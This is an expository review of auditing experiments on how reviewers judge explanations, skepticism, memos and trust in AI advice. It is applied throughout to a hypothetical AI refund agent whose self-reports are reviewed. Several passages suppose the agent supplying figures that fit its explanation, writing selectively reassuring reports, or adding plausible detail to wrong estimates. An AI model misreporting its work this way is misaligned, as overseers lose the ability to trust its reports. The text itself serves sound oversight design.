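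#### How many alternatives to consider

Chung describes an experiment in which Heiman told auditors that the accounts contained an error and asked how likely it was that the company had recorded next year's credit sales in the current year. Auditors who then considered five alternative explanations supplied by Heiman lowered their estimates. In a second experiment, the number of alternatives affected the auditors' estimates, but the strength of the alternatives did not. A reviewer who responds this way can lose confidence in a correct explanation after considering many weak alternatives.

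Having to think up a long list may have the opposite effect. Thibodeau, Rose and colleagues (2019), in *Analytical Procedures*, studied 92 senior auditors from two of the four largest accounting firms. Auditors who generated more possible misstatements found the task harder, relied more on the client's explanation, and as a result gave lower estimates of the risk of fraud. This is probably because people take their own difficulty as a sign that there are few good alternatives. Someone who struggles to find a sixth cause for the refunds may find the campaign a more convincing explanation, even though the first two alternatives were good.

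The results are compatible, because reading a list takes much less effort than producing one. They support asking a reviewer for one or two checkable alternatives rather than requiring ten.

### Is the stated cause large enough?

The sufficiency check asks whether the stated cause is large enough, and of the right pattern, to produce the whole anomaly.

Suppose the shop's marketing team confirms that the sales campaign took place and added 500 refunds averaging $20 each. The campaign then accounts for $10,000 of the $40,000 excess and leaves $30,000 unexplained. To account for the full excess, it would have needed to add 2,000 refunds averaging $20, or 500 averaging $80.

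The reviewer can also check the explanation against other figures and dates. If new buyers return one order in four, 2,000 refunds imply 8,000 new orders, worth about $160,000 at $20 each. An increase of that size should be easy to find in the month's sales. If the campaign began on the 15th but refunds started rising on the 3rd, something else was raising them for at least 12 days.

Bell and Wright describe an accountant's version of the same check. The auditor works out which accounts the proposed cause would affect, and by how much, then makes the correction on paper to see whether the anomaly disappears. A wrong explanation may fail to remove much of the difference or may create a new discrepancy in another account. Taking the $10,000 out of the shop's refunds leaves $130,000, still well above the expected $100,000. According to Bell and Wright, many auditors who choose an incorrect explanation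 can easily disprove it once they ask whether it accounts for the discrepancies. They give no percentage, so it is unclear how many false explanations would pass the check.

The check should lead reviewers to reject fewer true explanations than a general effort to be more doubtful would. The reviewer can accept that the campaign caused $10,000 of refunds and still ask about the other $30,000. The main danger is that the reviewer insists on a single cause. Refunds might have risen because of a campaign, a faulty batch of kettles and a late delivery before a holiday, none of which explains the whole rise alone. The reviewer should add up the causes before deciding that the explanation fails.

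The sufficiency check also takes little work, since it requires one count and one average instead of 3,000 order files. But, like the expected total, these numbers must come from a source other than the refund agent, which could supply whatever figures make the arithmetic work. The check is good at catching explanations that weren't made to fit the figures, but it needs corroboration to catch those that were.

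In *The Effect of Client vs. Decision Aid as a Source of Explanations*, Anderson, Moreno and Mueller (2003) compared how auditors rated the same insufficient explanation when it came from a client and when it came from a decision aid. The guidance Ballou tested on auditors who review their colleagues' work included a reminder about sufficiency.

#### When a weak check passes

A check that finds nothing wrong can reassure people more than it should. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, asked audit seniors to estimate a company's interest revenue from highly aggregated loan data. This is a weak test because an unusually high figure for one type of loan can cancel out a low figure for another. The accounts contained a material misstatement. The estimate was close to the company's figure for some auditors and far from it for others,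 though both groups used an equally weak method.

Auditors whose estimate matched the company's figure rated the evidence as stronger than the other auditors did. Glover and colleagues then had both groups perform a more detailed calculation, which exposed the misstatement. The other group's opinion of the first test did not change, but the auditors who had seen a match lowered theirs to about the same level. They apparently could recognize a weak test but had not done so while the result was welcome.

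Auditors usually welcome a match. When the researchers asked 68 similar auditors whether they would prefer to find a significant difference or none, 56 chose none. A match can mean that the auditor has no more work to do in that area.

In a second experiment, auditors relied less on the test when they were told to describe its weaknesses before calculating its result. The same instruction had no effect on graduate students, who presumably did not know enough about what makes a test precise. The shop's reviewer could do something similar by deciding, before calling the marketing team, how many extra refunds would be too few to support the agent's explanation. A reviewer who waits until the team has answered "500" may be tempted to think that 500 is a lot.

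### Corroboration, motives and excuses

Glover, Jiambalvo and Kennedy studied what auditors do when an explanation lacks corroboration from another source, and summarized their experiment in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 6* (2001). They gave 67 practicing auditors a case with a significant, unexpected fluctuation and management's explanation for it. The explanation had either extensive or minimal corroboration, and management had either a strong incentive or little incentive to misstate the results. The auditors then decided whether to change their preliminary plan for testing the accounts.

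Auditing standards call for auditors to change their plans when an explanation for a significant fluctuation lacks corroboration. When there was little corroboration and management had no explicit incentive to misstate, only 25% of the auditors revised their plans. When management had an incentive, 56% increased their tests. Each condition had only about 17 auditors, so the difference is roughly five people. Perhaps more strikingly, more than 40% did not extend their tests even when management had an obvious motive to misstate and almost no supporting evidence.

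It makes sense for auditors to be more careful with a manager who stands to gain from misleading them, but a manager with no reason to lie can still be mistaken. The auditors in the low-incentive condition may have treated the lack of a reason to lie as evidence that the explanation was right.

The behavior also seems to occur outside experiments. The Journal of Accountancy article on biases cites a 2010 study by Trompeter and Wright, in which as many as a third of auditors may not always have followed up clients' explanations. It also cites Messier, Simon and Smith (2013), who reviewed two decades of experiments on analytical procedures. They concluded that even experienced auditors fail to seek further evidence when a client's explanation seems plausible, and that auditors are likely to give that explanation too much weight compared with other evidence.

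The same article offers motivated reasoning as one cause. People tend to interpret information in line with their goals, and an auditor's goals can include staying within a time budget and on good terms with the client. An auditor who is already over that budget has a motive to judge the client's explanation reasonable. This is consistent with the finding that 56 auditors preferred to find no difference, though that survey did not measure whether the preference led anyone to accept a false explanation.

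Explanations can also persuade an auditor who has already found a misstatement and needs to know whether it was an accident. In *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle distinguish an excuse, which makes the act seem unintentional (such as "I forgot"), from a justification, which makes it seem appropriate (such as "Everyone in our industry records it this way").

In the first of two experiments, managers concealing that a misstatement was deliberate tended to use excuses when they had left information out of a document rather than put misleading information in. In the second, auditors who received such excuses became less skeptical, particularly when the misstatement was an omission. These excuses are hard to disprove because forgetting to include a figure and choosing to leave it out produce the same document. The sufficiency check doesn't help here either,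 since the auditor already knows the size of the misstatement and the excuse concerns only the state of mind behind it.

### From a written case to a real review

Auditors who read a written case in an experiment cannot walk through a warehouse, call a supplier or ask the manager a second question. They also face no angry client and lose no fee if they insist on more evidence. The lack of evidence probably leads them to accept false explanations more often than they would in practice, but the lack of pressure probably has the opposite effect, so it is hard to know whether the percentages are too high or too low.

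The experiments also differ from ordinary audits because their errors are planted. Glover and colleagues point out that auditors seldom meet material misstatements in their daily work and therefore usually expect to find none. Accepting a plausible explanation will be right most of the time in that work, but it is always wrong in an experiment that gives every participant a false explanation. So if 12 of 42 auditors were wrong in a case with a planted problem, it does not follow that auditors are wrong about 29% of the explanations they hear.

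The samples are small, and many participants were fairly junior. Koonce's auditors averaged under three years' experience. Chung's accountants averaged about ten months in auditing, and 39% had no auditing experience. Bedard and Maroney's results suggest that senior people would handle contradictory evidence better, but Messier and colleagues found the basic weakness among experienced auditors too.

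The explainer is the part of these experiments that is hardest to apply to a machine. Auditors heard from a company's manager, and they know a good deal about managers, who may have bonuses that depend on profits, can be forgetful, and risk prosecution if they commit fraud. Glover, Jiambalvo and Kennedy could make auditors more careful by mentioning an incentive to misstate. The refund agent has no bonus, and its reviewer may not know what its training rewarded. A reviewer who waits for a visible motive before asking for corroboration could easily treat the agent like the managers with no incentive to misstate. Those managers' uncorroborated explanations led only a quarter of the auditors to change their plans.

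## Experiments on professional skepticism and the review of written work

Auditing standards require professional skepticism on every audit, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically, even when no one has an apparent motive to mislead the auditor. Researchers disagree about how much an auditor should doubt an explanation before seeing any evidence.

### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

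Professional skepticism can mean neutrality, where the auditor assumes neither that the client's managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, or presumptive doubt, where the auditor assumes some dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise. In his 2009 review of the research, Nelson leaned towards presumptive doubt. He counted auditors as more skeptical if, given the same information, they saw a higher risk that a statement in the accounts was wrong.

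The choice would matter for the refund agent. In the earlier example, the reviewer started from a 10% chance of a fault and could close the case once the marketing team's count supported the explanation. A reviewer who presumes that the agent is unreliable might start from 20% instead. The same passed check then leaves a chance of about 5.3%, just above the 5% threshold, so this reviewer orders a $500 investigation. The investigation is worth the money only if the agent has become less reliable. Presumptive doubt changes the reviewer's starting point but doesn't make the check any better at separating sound months from faulty ones.

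Researchers usually measure neutrality with a questionnaire that Hurtt published in 2010. Its 30 statements cover six traits: a questioning mind, a tendency to suspend judgment, a search for knowledge, an interest in why people act as they do, autonomy, and self-esteem. Someone can score high on all six without thinking badly of other people. To measure presumptive doubt, researchers have used the psychologist Julian Rotter's scale of trust in others, counting the least trusting people as the most skeptical.

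Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, compared the two measures among 96 Dutch auditors from the four largest firms. The inverted trust scale was the better predictor of skeptical judgments and decisions, particularly when the client's control environment was risky. (The control environment is the management attitudes and oversight within which a company's controls operate.)

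This comparison doesn't establish that distrustful auditors are better at telling true explanations from false ones. If doubting the client more is what makes a judgment skeptical, a scale that identifies distrustful people has an advantage in predicting it. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, likewise object to treating skepticism as mere doubt. They divide it into a mindset, which concerns how critically an auditor analyzes evidence, and an attitude, which includes the auditor's beliefs and feelings about risk. In their account, the attitude helps predict how much evidence auditors collect.

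*Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III*, the International Federation of Accountants' review of research from 2013 to 2015, reports that both a questioning mind and presumptive doubt predict auditors' skeptical judgments. It also reports that auditors generally become more skeptical with experience.

### A reader who has only the file

Some of the skepticism in an audit has to come from a reviewer who has not spoken to the client. A junior auditor, the preparer, asks the client's management to explain an anomaly, gathers evidence and writes a conclusion in the working papers. A senior auditor or audit manager then reads the file and signs it off or sends it back. Someone reading an AI agent's report on its own work similarly has a conclusion, a justification and whatever evidence the agent chose to include.

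Ballou describes a model by Rich, Solomon and Trotman in which the reviewer receives a persuasive message from both the client and the preparer. The reviewer must judge whether each knows the facts and is reporting them truthfully. A preparer who believes a false explanation may write it up more convincingly than the client told it.

In experiments that Ballou summarizes, reviewers thought of more alternative explanations than preparers did and remembered more of the information that conflicted with the preparer's conclusion. Managers were better at finding conceptual errors, and seniors at finding mechanical ones. But Moeckel and Plumlee found in 1989 that auditors were often as confident in their inaccurate memories of a file as in their accurate ones. Some confused their own inferences with evidence they had read. In the same way, the shop's reviewer could remember seeing a warehouse count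 that the agent's report only implied.

### Review notes and a memory aid

Audit reviewers traditionally write review notes, which list what is wrong with a file and what the preparer should do about it. Ballou wanted to know whether writing them protects reviewers from accepting a client's false explanation. Writing notes might work like a counterexplanation, by making reviewers think of reasons to doubt the client. But it might also add to the work of reviewers, who already have to check that the file is legible, consistent and complete.

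He recruited 56 senior auditors and 22 managers from two international accounting firms, all with experience of financial services clients. They reviewed a file about an invented bank, NorthBank, whose interest income had fallen sharply as a percentage of its earning assets (mainly loans and securities). The bank gave the innocent explanations that yields on its securities had dropped and that it had moved from mortgages into commercial loans that paid less. The preparer had accepted both.

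Ballou made sure that the file had no arithmetic errors or contradictions. Its only serious flaw was that the evidence did not adequately support the explanation or rule out a misstatement. He also gave the reviewers little reason for suspicion. The bank was healthy, its managers had high integrity, and the preparer ranked in the top 10% of the office and had already used 4.5 of the 5 hours budgeted for the test.

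One group only reviewed the file, and another also wrote review notes. A third first read a page of reminders, which Ballou called a decision aid, and a fourth read the reminders and wrote notes. According to the page, an explanation may be false, or may be true but not enough to account for the change. Its instructions were to consider other causes, such as seasonal patterns, the economy, errors and irregularities, compare the client with earlier years and similar companies, and look for evidence that quantified the explanation. It included no specific causes for the bank's decline, because a partial list can stop people from thinking of others.

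The reviewers then gave four ratings from 0 to 100: how likely the explanation was to account for at least 85% of the decline, how close the file was to needing no more evidence, how much evidence it contained, and how relevant that evidence was. Ballou added the ratings, so a higher total meant a more favorable view of a file that did not deserve one. Later he asked which alternative causes the reviewers had considered.

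| Group | Reviewers | Average total rating | Alternative causes listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 229.0 | 1.29 |
| Review notes only | 19 | 238.6 | 1.47 |
| Reminders only | 18 | 198.9 | 2.17 |
| Both | 19 | 231.9 | 1.58 |

Ballou concluded that review notes increased the risk of false acceptance, that the reminders reduced it, and that the two effects canceled out. His data support only part of this conclusion. Reviewers who wrote notes rated the file less than 10 points higher than reviewers with neither notes nor reminders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ballou's main statistical test was significant, but with the weights he chose, it compared only the notes group with the reminders group. We therefore can't tell from it whether the notes made reviewers more lenient, the reminders made them stricter, or both.

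The 30-point effect of the reminders is more promising, but with groups this small and ratings this spread out, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in seven. Ballou also tried a simpler description of the results, in which the reminders-only group differs from the other three groups, which are all alike. It fitted slightly better than the pattern he had predicted, though he thought of it only after seeing the data. If this description is right, writing notes does no harm by itself but may undo the benefit of the reminders.

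The ratings are also only a proxy for deciding whether to sign off the file, which reviewers did not do. There was no true cause to discover because the bank was invented. No one reviewed a well-supported file, so we don't know whether the reminders would have made reviewers harsher on good work too.

#### Did the notes use up attention?

Ballou's explanation is limited attention. To find an alternative cause, a reviewer has to search memory while keeping the rest of the file in mind. The reminders make that search easier by organizing it, while writing notes takes attention away from it.

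The reviewers' notes fit this account fairly well. Two independent judges found that only 7 of the 38 sets of notes contained a counterexplanation or an alternative cause, yet the reviewers classified about three-quarters of their notes as requests for more evidence. They apparently sensed that the file contained too little evidence but seldom said what else might have happened. A note asking the refund agent for "more support for the campaign" would have the same weakness, since the agent could satisfy it with more details about the campaign.

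The results for listed alternatives are mixed. Among reviewers who had read the reminders, those who also wrote notes listed fewer alternatives (1.58 against 2.17), as the attention account predicts. Without the reminders, however, note-writers listed slightly more than the others. Ballou did not measure the strain on attention directly and called for an experiment that would. The groups reported similar effort, so laziness is not an obvious explanation.

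Ballou also considered whether the page of reminders had hinted to reviewers that something was wrong. If so, he argued, the group that also wrote notes should have taken the same hint, but its ratings were no lower than those of reviewers who did neither. This argument is reasonable, but someone who has written "get more evidence" may also feel that the problem is being dealt with and rate the file more kindly. Ballou's data cannot distinguish the effect of that feeling from the effect of a shortage of attention.

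The reminders seemed to help the reviewers who needed them most. Of the 77 who answered the later questions, 47 were at least as worried about costly, unnecessary investigations as about accepting an unjustified explanation. In this group, the average rating was 177.9 with only the reminders and 242.9 with neither reminders nor notes. The reminders did not help the 30 who worried more about unjustified acceptance, whose average ratings were 232.0 and 208.0 under the same two conditions. Careful reviewers may already do what the page recommends. But Ballou asked about these worries after the review, so the reminders could have influenced the answers.

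A reminder page takes a few minutes to read, so the shop would lose little by trying one. If Ballou is right about attention, the reviewer should also decide what else could have raised refunds before writing comments on the agent's report, though he did not test that order.

### Memos that list the good and the bad

Perhaps the preparer could help by writing a more balanced file. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, tested this with a case based on a real company that had suffered a fraud. Auditors assessed how likely the company's control environment was to prevent fraud, and justified their assessment in one of three kinds of memo. A supporting memo gave the case for the auditor's conclusion, and a balanced memo gave evidence on both sides. A component memo listed the important positive and negative evidence on each part of the control environment.

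Those who wrote the component memo were the most misled, even though that type of memo sounds the most thorough. They rated the control environment as more likely to prevent fraud than either of the other groups did, including the auditors who had argued only for their own conclusion. The type of memo could also affect the judgments of the auditors who reviewed it.

Agoglia and colleagues attribute this to the mix of evidence. Most features of a company's control environment can be good even when a fraud is under way. Suppose a company has 20 reassuring features and 5 worrying ones, spread over five components. If an auditor writes a balanced memo using the three strongest points on each side, half of the memo will be warnings. If the auditor instead lists every feature component by component, four-fifths of the memo will be reassurance. The second memo draws attention to the number of good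 features, even though a single bad one may be enough to let a fraud through.

A report from the refund agent could mislead in this way without containing a false sentence. It might list correct approvals, matched payments, complete records and prompt replies to customers, and mention once that nothing stops the agent from paying the same claim twice. A reviewer who counts the points on each side would accept the report. Limiting each section to its most serious weakness and most important strength might help, but if the agent chose the points, it could still pick harmless weaknesses.

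The component memo led to a more optimistic assessment, which was less accurate because the company in the case had suffered a fraud. That assessment would have been closer to the truth for an honest company with the same features. In the experiment, this way of writing made people more lenient, which is a problem mainly when the few negative points matter most.

### What the superior wants to hear

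The reviewer usually has a superior too, and may know what that person thinks of the client. *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* (Duh, Chang and Chen, 2007) describes a 1996 experiment in which Peecher tested the effect of this knowledge. Auditors assessed a client's explanations for changes that had increased its income. Peecher led one group to believe that they should use the client's insights to make the audit more efficient, another that they should be objective, and a third that they should be skeptical.

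When the client had high integrity, auditors encouraged to use its insights found its explanations more plausible than the other two groups did. When the client had low integrity, auditors encouraged to be skeptical rated its explanations no lower than the other groups did. So if a manager tells the shop's reviewer that "the agent usually knows best", a poster about staying skeptical may not undo the harm.

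Duh and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment by Turner that measured what auditors looked at. Auditors who knew that their reviewer tended to believe the client examined fewer pieces of evidence than those with a skeptical reviewer, and more of their search followed directly from the client's explanation. Auditors who didn't know their reviewer's preference generally behaved as if the reviewer were skeptical, so a reviewer could get much of the benefit of being skeptical by not revealing a preference.

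In their own experiment, Duh and colleagues asked 136 auditors for a judgment before and after revealing the reviewer's preference. Some auditors assessed a manager's explanation for a sharp rise in gross margin. Others assessed a company's purchasing controls after finding that 2 of 32 orders did not match the invoices. The reviewer's preference shifted judgments about the margin, especially when the reviewer tended to believe the client, but not judgments about the controls. Duh and colleagues had predicted this difference because evaluating controls is a more structured task, with clearer rules and fewer possible answers. This result is another reason for the shop to decide in advance what would count as support for the agent's explanation.

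The effect may occur only when the reviewer's preference is fairly obvious. When Duh and colleagues first tried Peecher's wording on auditors, they found no significant differences in what the auditors thought the reviewer wanted. They had to revise the materials twice before the auditors could reliably identify the preference. The final version also told the auditors that the manager's evaluation would affect their pay and promotion.

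### Skepticism that finds nothing

Supervisors also influence reviewers by how they judge the work afterwards. In an experiment published in 2016, Brazel and colleagues found that evaluators penalized auditors who had been appropriately skeptical but had not found a misstatement. Psychologists call it an outcome effect when people judge a decision by how it turned out, including things the person who made it could not have known.

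In the refund example, the shop should investigate even after a good explanation from the agent, but about 91 of every 100 such investigations would find nothing. A supervisor who gives credit only for faults found would mark the reviewer down for most of these correct decisions, and the reviewer would soon learn to accept the explanation.

Frequent false alarms can discourage follow-up in a similar way. In an experiment by Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), practicing auditors showed low levels of skepticism towards warnings from data analysis tools with higher rates of false positives. Some of this may be sensible, since a warning from a tool whose warnings are usually false is weaker evidence of a fault. It is a mistake only if auditors ignore warnings that are still worth investigating.

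Lawsuits, by contrast, give auditors a reason to be skeptical. Ballou cites Palmrose's list of court cases against auditors from 1960 to 1990. None of the cases concerned an auditor who had reported a misstatement that the client had not made. In 31 cases about negligent procedures, plaintiffs won 16 verdicts, which cost accounting firms an estimated $79 million. A false acceptance can therefore be very expensive, but all auditors have supervisors and few will ever face such a case.

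### Analyses that someone else built

Auditors increasingly use charts and other data tools to look for anomalies, and often a colleague built the tool. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) asked whether who built the tool affects what auditors do when it reveals a problem. They gave 173 experienced auditors in the Netherlands a case in which a company's sales had grown in line with its budget, its industry and its related accounts. But its nonfinancial figures, such as the number of employees and the floor space of its facilities, had dropped sharply, a mismatch that may mean the company was inventing sales.

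One group took part in developing five charts of these data. They wrote down what data they would use and where they would get it, read about the many hours they had supposedly spent, and drew one chart that showed nothing suspicious. Another group was told that a colleague called Sam had made the charts. A third group was given Sam's charts and a memo on how he had chosen and checked the data. All three groups received the same five charts and underlying figures.

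| Group | Wanted more testing | Acted on the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Helped develop the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The first column includes any further testing of sales. The second counts only auditors who specifically said they would test the nonfinancial figures, ask the client about them or tell their own manager. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025), a press release about the published study, combines the two by describing the 54% as auditors who wanted more work and went to their boss or to the client's management. The working paper's figures for acting on the warning sign are lower, and the difference between 37% and 21% is only marginally significant.

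The memo's effect also depends on the measure. NC State presents the rise from 26% to 34% as a substantial improvement, but in the working paper it is small enough to be due to chance. The share of auditors who acted on the warning sign itself rose from 21% to 47%, which is stronger evidence for the memo.

Auditors who inherited the charts seem to have noticed the problem about as often as the others, but the groups differed in what they did about it. When Li and colleagues asked afterwards about inconsistencies in the data, the groups did not differ significantly in how many auditors mentioned the nonfinancial figures. The groups were also about equally confident in the charts.

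Li and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that the analysis was "theirs" and theirs to follow up. Auditors who helped develop the charts rated this feeling at 4.7 out of 10, while those who inherited the charts rated it at 3.6, and the ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference in further testing. But the first group had also just thought about which data they would need, and that alone might have made them more willing to pursue a mismatch. Ownership did not explain the memo's effect in the main analysis. In a further analysis, the memo helped only auditors who scored high on empathy, a result that needs replication.

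Li and colleagues also had one group of auditors work from the figures without charts. In this group, 53% acted on the warning sign, compared with 21% of those who had inherited charts without a memo. Compared with the auditors who had helped develop the charts, the group without charts spent about 42% more time on the information and opened the raw data 73% more often. As in most of these experiments, the warning sign was present for everyone, so the results cannot show how many auditors would have investigated an innocent mismatch. Still, for a shop that plans to give its reviewer a ready-made dashboard of the agent's refunds, the comparison is a reason to have the reviewer open some of the raw figures too.

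## Experiments on who, or what, gives the explanation

In the chart experiment, auditors looked at the same five charts but responded differently depending on whether they had helped make them. In a standard design for studying how a message's source affects people, psychologists give everyone the same message, change only the named source, and measure how far opinions move. This design isolates source credibility, which is how competent and honest people think the source is.

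### The same message from different sources

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources when they first read it. Four weeks later, however, arguments from the less credible sources were just as likely to have changed people's minds as those from more credible ones, according to a textbook summary, Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people had gradually separated the content from its source, so their skepticism faded and they accepted the material.

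Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, but the gap between sources can close in two ways. People may come to believe the dubious source more than they did at first. Or the trusted source's influence may fade while the dubious source's stays low, which Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues call a relative sleeper effect. Only in the first case has a discredited claim become more persuasive. A reviewer who doubts the refund agent's story in June could still remember in September the claim that a campaign raised refunds, but forget that only the agent made it. Recording the source next to the claim would take a few words.

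McCallen, Agoglia and Bennett (2020), in *Re-thinking Source Credibility*, found that unconvincing evidence from a credible source became more persuasive to auditors over time. They attribute this partly to current practice, which leads auditors to consider a manager's overall credibility, even though an expert in one area may know little about another. A documentation step that made auditors consider the source's competence in the matter at hand reduced the effect. The refund agent may likewise be very good at interpreting customers' complaints but have little information about how a sales campaign affects returns.

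Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of such research. Highly credible sources generally persuaded people more, although under some conditions they persuaded people less. These studies mostly measured persuasion, so they show that people use the source as evidence, but not that they use it well. Using it is often reasonable because, by the odds rule, an explanation deserves more weight if its source would seldom offer an innocent story to cover up a fault.

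### Competence and honesty

A source can be wrong because it doesn't know the truth or because it doesn't report it. Maksymov (2015), in *Auditor evaluation of others' credibility*, uses this distinction between competence and trustworthiness to organize the experiments on auditors, a literature he calls fragmented and scarce. If a manager misunderstands the figures, the auditor can ask someone who knows the business better, but if the manager has a reason to mislead, the auditor needs a source with no stake in the answer. Reimers and Fennema (1999), in *The audit review process and sensitivity to information source objectivity*, give the usual ranking, in which third parties are more objective than the client.

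A machine is hard to place in that ranking. The refund agent has no bonus to protect, so it may look as objective as a third party, but it is the party under review. It may also lack the information needed to explain why refunds rose.

### Too much trust in a decision aid

Anderson and colleagues suspected that auditors would see a decision aid, a tool designed to support their judgment, as highly objective and would therefore judge its explanations too generously. They gave auditors explanations that could not fully account for an unusual fluctuation. The auditors rated the same explanations as more sufficient when a decision aid had provided them than when the client had.

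The source matters to whether the stated cause occurred, because a client might invent it. It matters much less to whether the cause is large enough to explain the anomaly, since the arithmetic of the sufficiency check is the same whoever suggested the cause. The auditors apparently let the source's standing influence their answer to a question that is largely about size.

In this comparison, auditors may have trusted the aid too much, or they may have rated the client's explanations lower because clients have motives to mislead. Since every explanation was insufficient, the result doesn't show whether auditors would have been equally generous to good explanations from the aid. If they would have been, the aid made them more lenient without changing how well they told good explanations from bad ones.

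A tool may also reassure people about matters it has not examined. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* reports an experiment with experienced auditors from one of the four largest firms. Their checklist covered only whether a disclosure contained all the required elements, but using it biased their judgments of whether aggressive reporting was acceptable. A refund agent's report that every claim has a complete record could similarly bias a reviewer's judgment of whether the claims were valid.

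### Too little trust in an AI specialist

Other experiments find the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, the working-paper version of a study by Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, gives two earlier examples. People gave less weight to a stock forecast when they believed a computer model had produced it. People predicting students' performance preferred their own predictions to an algorithm's, even after feedback showed that the algorithm was more accurate.

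In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found the same bias among auditors. In the working paper, 170 audit seniors reviewed a bank's reserve for bad loans. Evidence from their own firm's specialist suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank had used only the two most aggressive of three price indices to update the values of the property securing its loans. Some auditors read that the specialist was a group of people, and others read that it was an AI system. Both groups saw the same report and the same description of its accuracy. The auditors then proposed an adjustment to the bank's figure, with a larger adjustment indicating more reliance on the specialist.

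When the bank had used a structured method based on market data, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $19.8 million after hearing from the human specialists and $11.2 million after hearing from the AI. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgment, the averages were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditors therefore discounted the AI mainly when the client's side of the argument looked stronger. This qualification is weaker than the rest of the result, because it is statistically significant only when the researchers exclude 29 auditors who had misremembered the case.

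#### What a more specific explanation does

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested whether a fuller explanation changes this. They gave 98 audit managers a case about an insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. The audit firm's specialist, either a human group or an AI system, estimated the claims at $588 million. The $28 million difference came mostly from forecasts of how much people would travel after the pandemic, since more travel means more car accidents. Half the managers read a brief memo on the specialist's methods, and the other half read the same memo with an added section on the specific factors behind the specialist's forecast. The table shows the average adjustments the managers proposed.

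| Specialist | Brief memo | More specific memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $19.2 million | $15.7 million |
| AI | $12.8 million | $16.7 million |

Managers relied clearly less on the AI than on the human specialist when the memo was brief, but about equally on the two when it was specific. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which people fall back on cues such as the source when they can't examine the arguments. The two changes that made reliance about equal are less certain. The $3.9 million rise for the AI was only marginally significant, and the $3.5 million fall for the human specialist was not significant.

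Nobody knows the right reserve in this case, so more reliance was not necessarily better. The rise in reliance may also be a weakness with language models, because a model can easily add plausible factors to a wrong estimate. If specific detail overcomes reviewers' distrust of a machine, it can do so even when that distrust is justified.

#### Adaptive systems and threatened experts

Auditors also respond to what they are told about how a system works. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, gave 100 experienced auditors a case in which their firm's algorithm valued a patent far below the client's estimate. Half read that the algorithm could learn and adapt, and half that it was fixed. When forecasts of natural gas prices, a key input, were highly uncertain, auditors proposed adjustments averaging $6.6 million with the learning algorithm and $5.0 million with the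 fixed one. The difference was only marginally significant, and there was no clear difference when prices were more predictable. In a second experiment, 145 people with business degrees also relied more on the learning algorithm when uncertainty was high.

The auditors had only the firm's description of the system, with no record of whether its adaptations had improved its estimates. Preferring an adaptive system seems sensible when conditions are changing, but a reviewer may be no more able to check the claim that a system learns from new data than to check the estimate itself.

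Some distrust may depend more on the reviewer than on the machine. *Coping with changing skill requirements* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which auditors who felt inadequate in digital skills discounted a specialist's advice more when the specialist had relied more heavily on AI. They also thought less of the specialist's competence. According to *How Self-Affirmation Helps Auditors Use AI-Supported Advice* (Moone, 2026), the researchers tried a remedy in which some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills just before the case, while others wrote about their weakest or, in the second experiment, about their commute. Those who wrote about their strengths were less likely to discount the AI-supported advice.

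The advice in these experiments was of high quality, so auditors were wrong to discount it. The same exercise might also make them more likely to accept bad AI-supported advice. Testing this would require an experiment with both good and bad advice.

### When people trust the machine and when they don't

Algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion, means giving a computer's advice more weight than a person's. The experiments on auditors suggest several reasons why aversion appears in some settings and appreciation in others.

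One difference is the source that each study compared with the machine. Anderson and colleagues compared a decision aid with a client, whose honesty auditors have a duty to question. Commerford and colleagues compared an AI with the firm's own human experts. An auditor could, without contradiction, trust a machine more than a client and less than a colleague. In their working paper, Commerford and colleagues also argue that the older studies of decision aids don't apply to AI, because checklists and similar aids don't produce evidence by simulating human judgment. That is true of a checklist that reminds auditors of a rule, but it is less convincing for Anderson's study, where the aid supplied explanations, much as a language model does.

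Familiarity with AI seems to matter too. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment on managers whose auditors challenged the value of a patent. Managers at companies that already used AI accepted a value nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when that figure came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Managers at companies with only human processes rated the two valuations as about equally reasonable. Only 4% of the audit seniors in the bank case had worked with AI on an audit, so their distrust may fade as these systems become routine.

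Both biases may also share a motive. Auditors who overrated the decision aid's explanation had less reason to keep investigating, and those who underrated the AI specialist had less reason to confront the client. Both errors thus led towards the convenient conclusion that the client's figures needed little or no correction. None of these experiments tested for a shared motive directly, but the possibility suggests watching for selective trust, in which a reviewer accepts the refund agent's reassurances and doubts its warnings.

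### Whether people learn which advisor to trust

In all of these experiments, people judged a source from its description, but with longer experience they might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with conversations.

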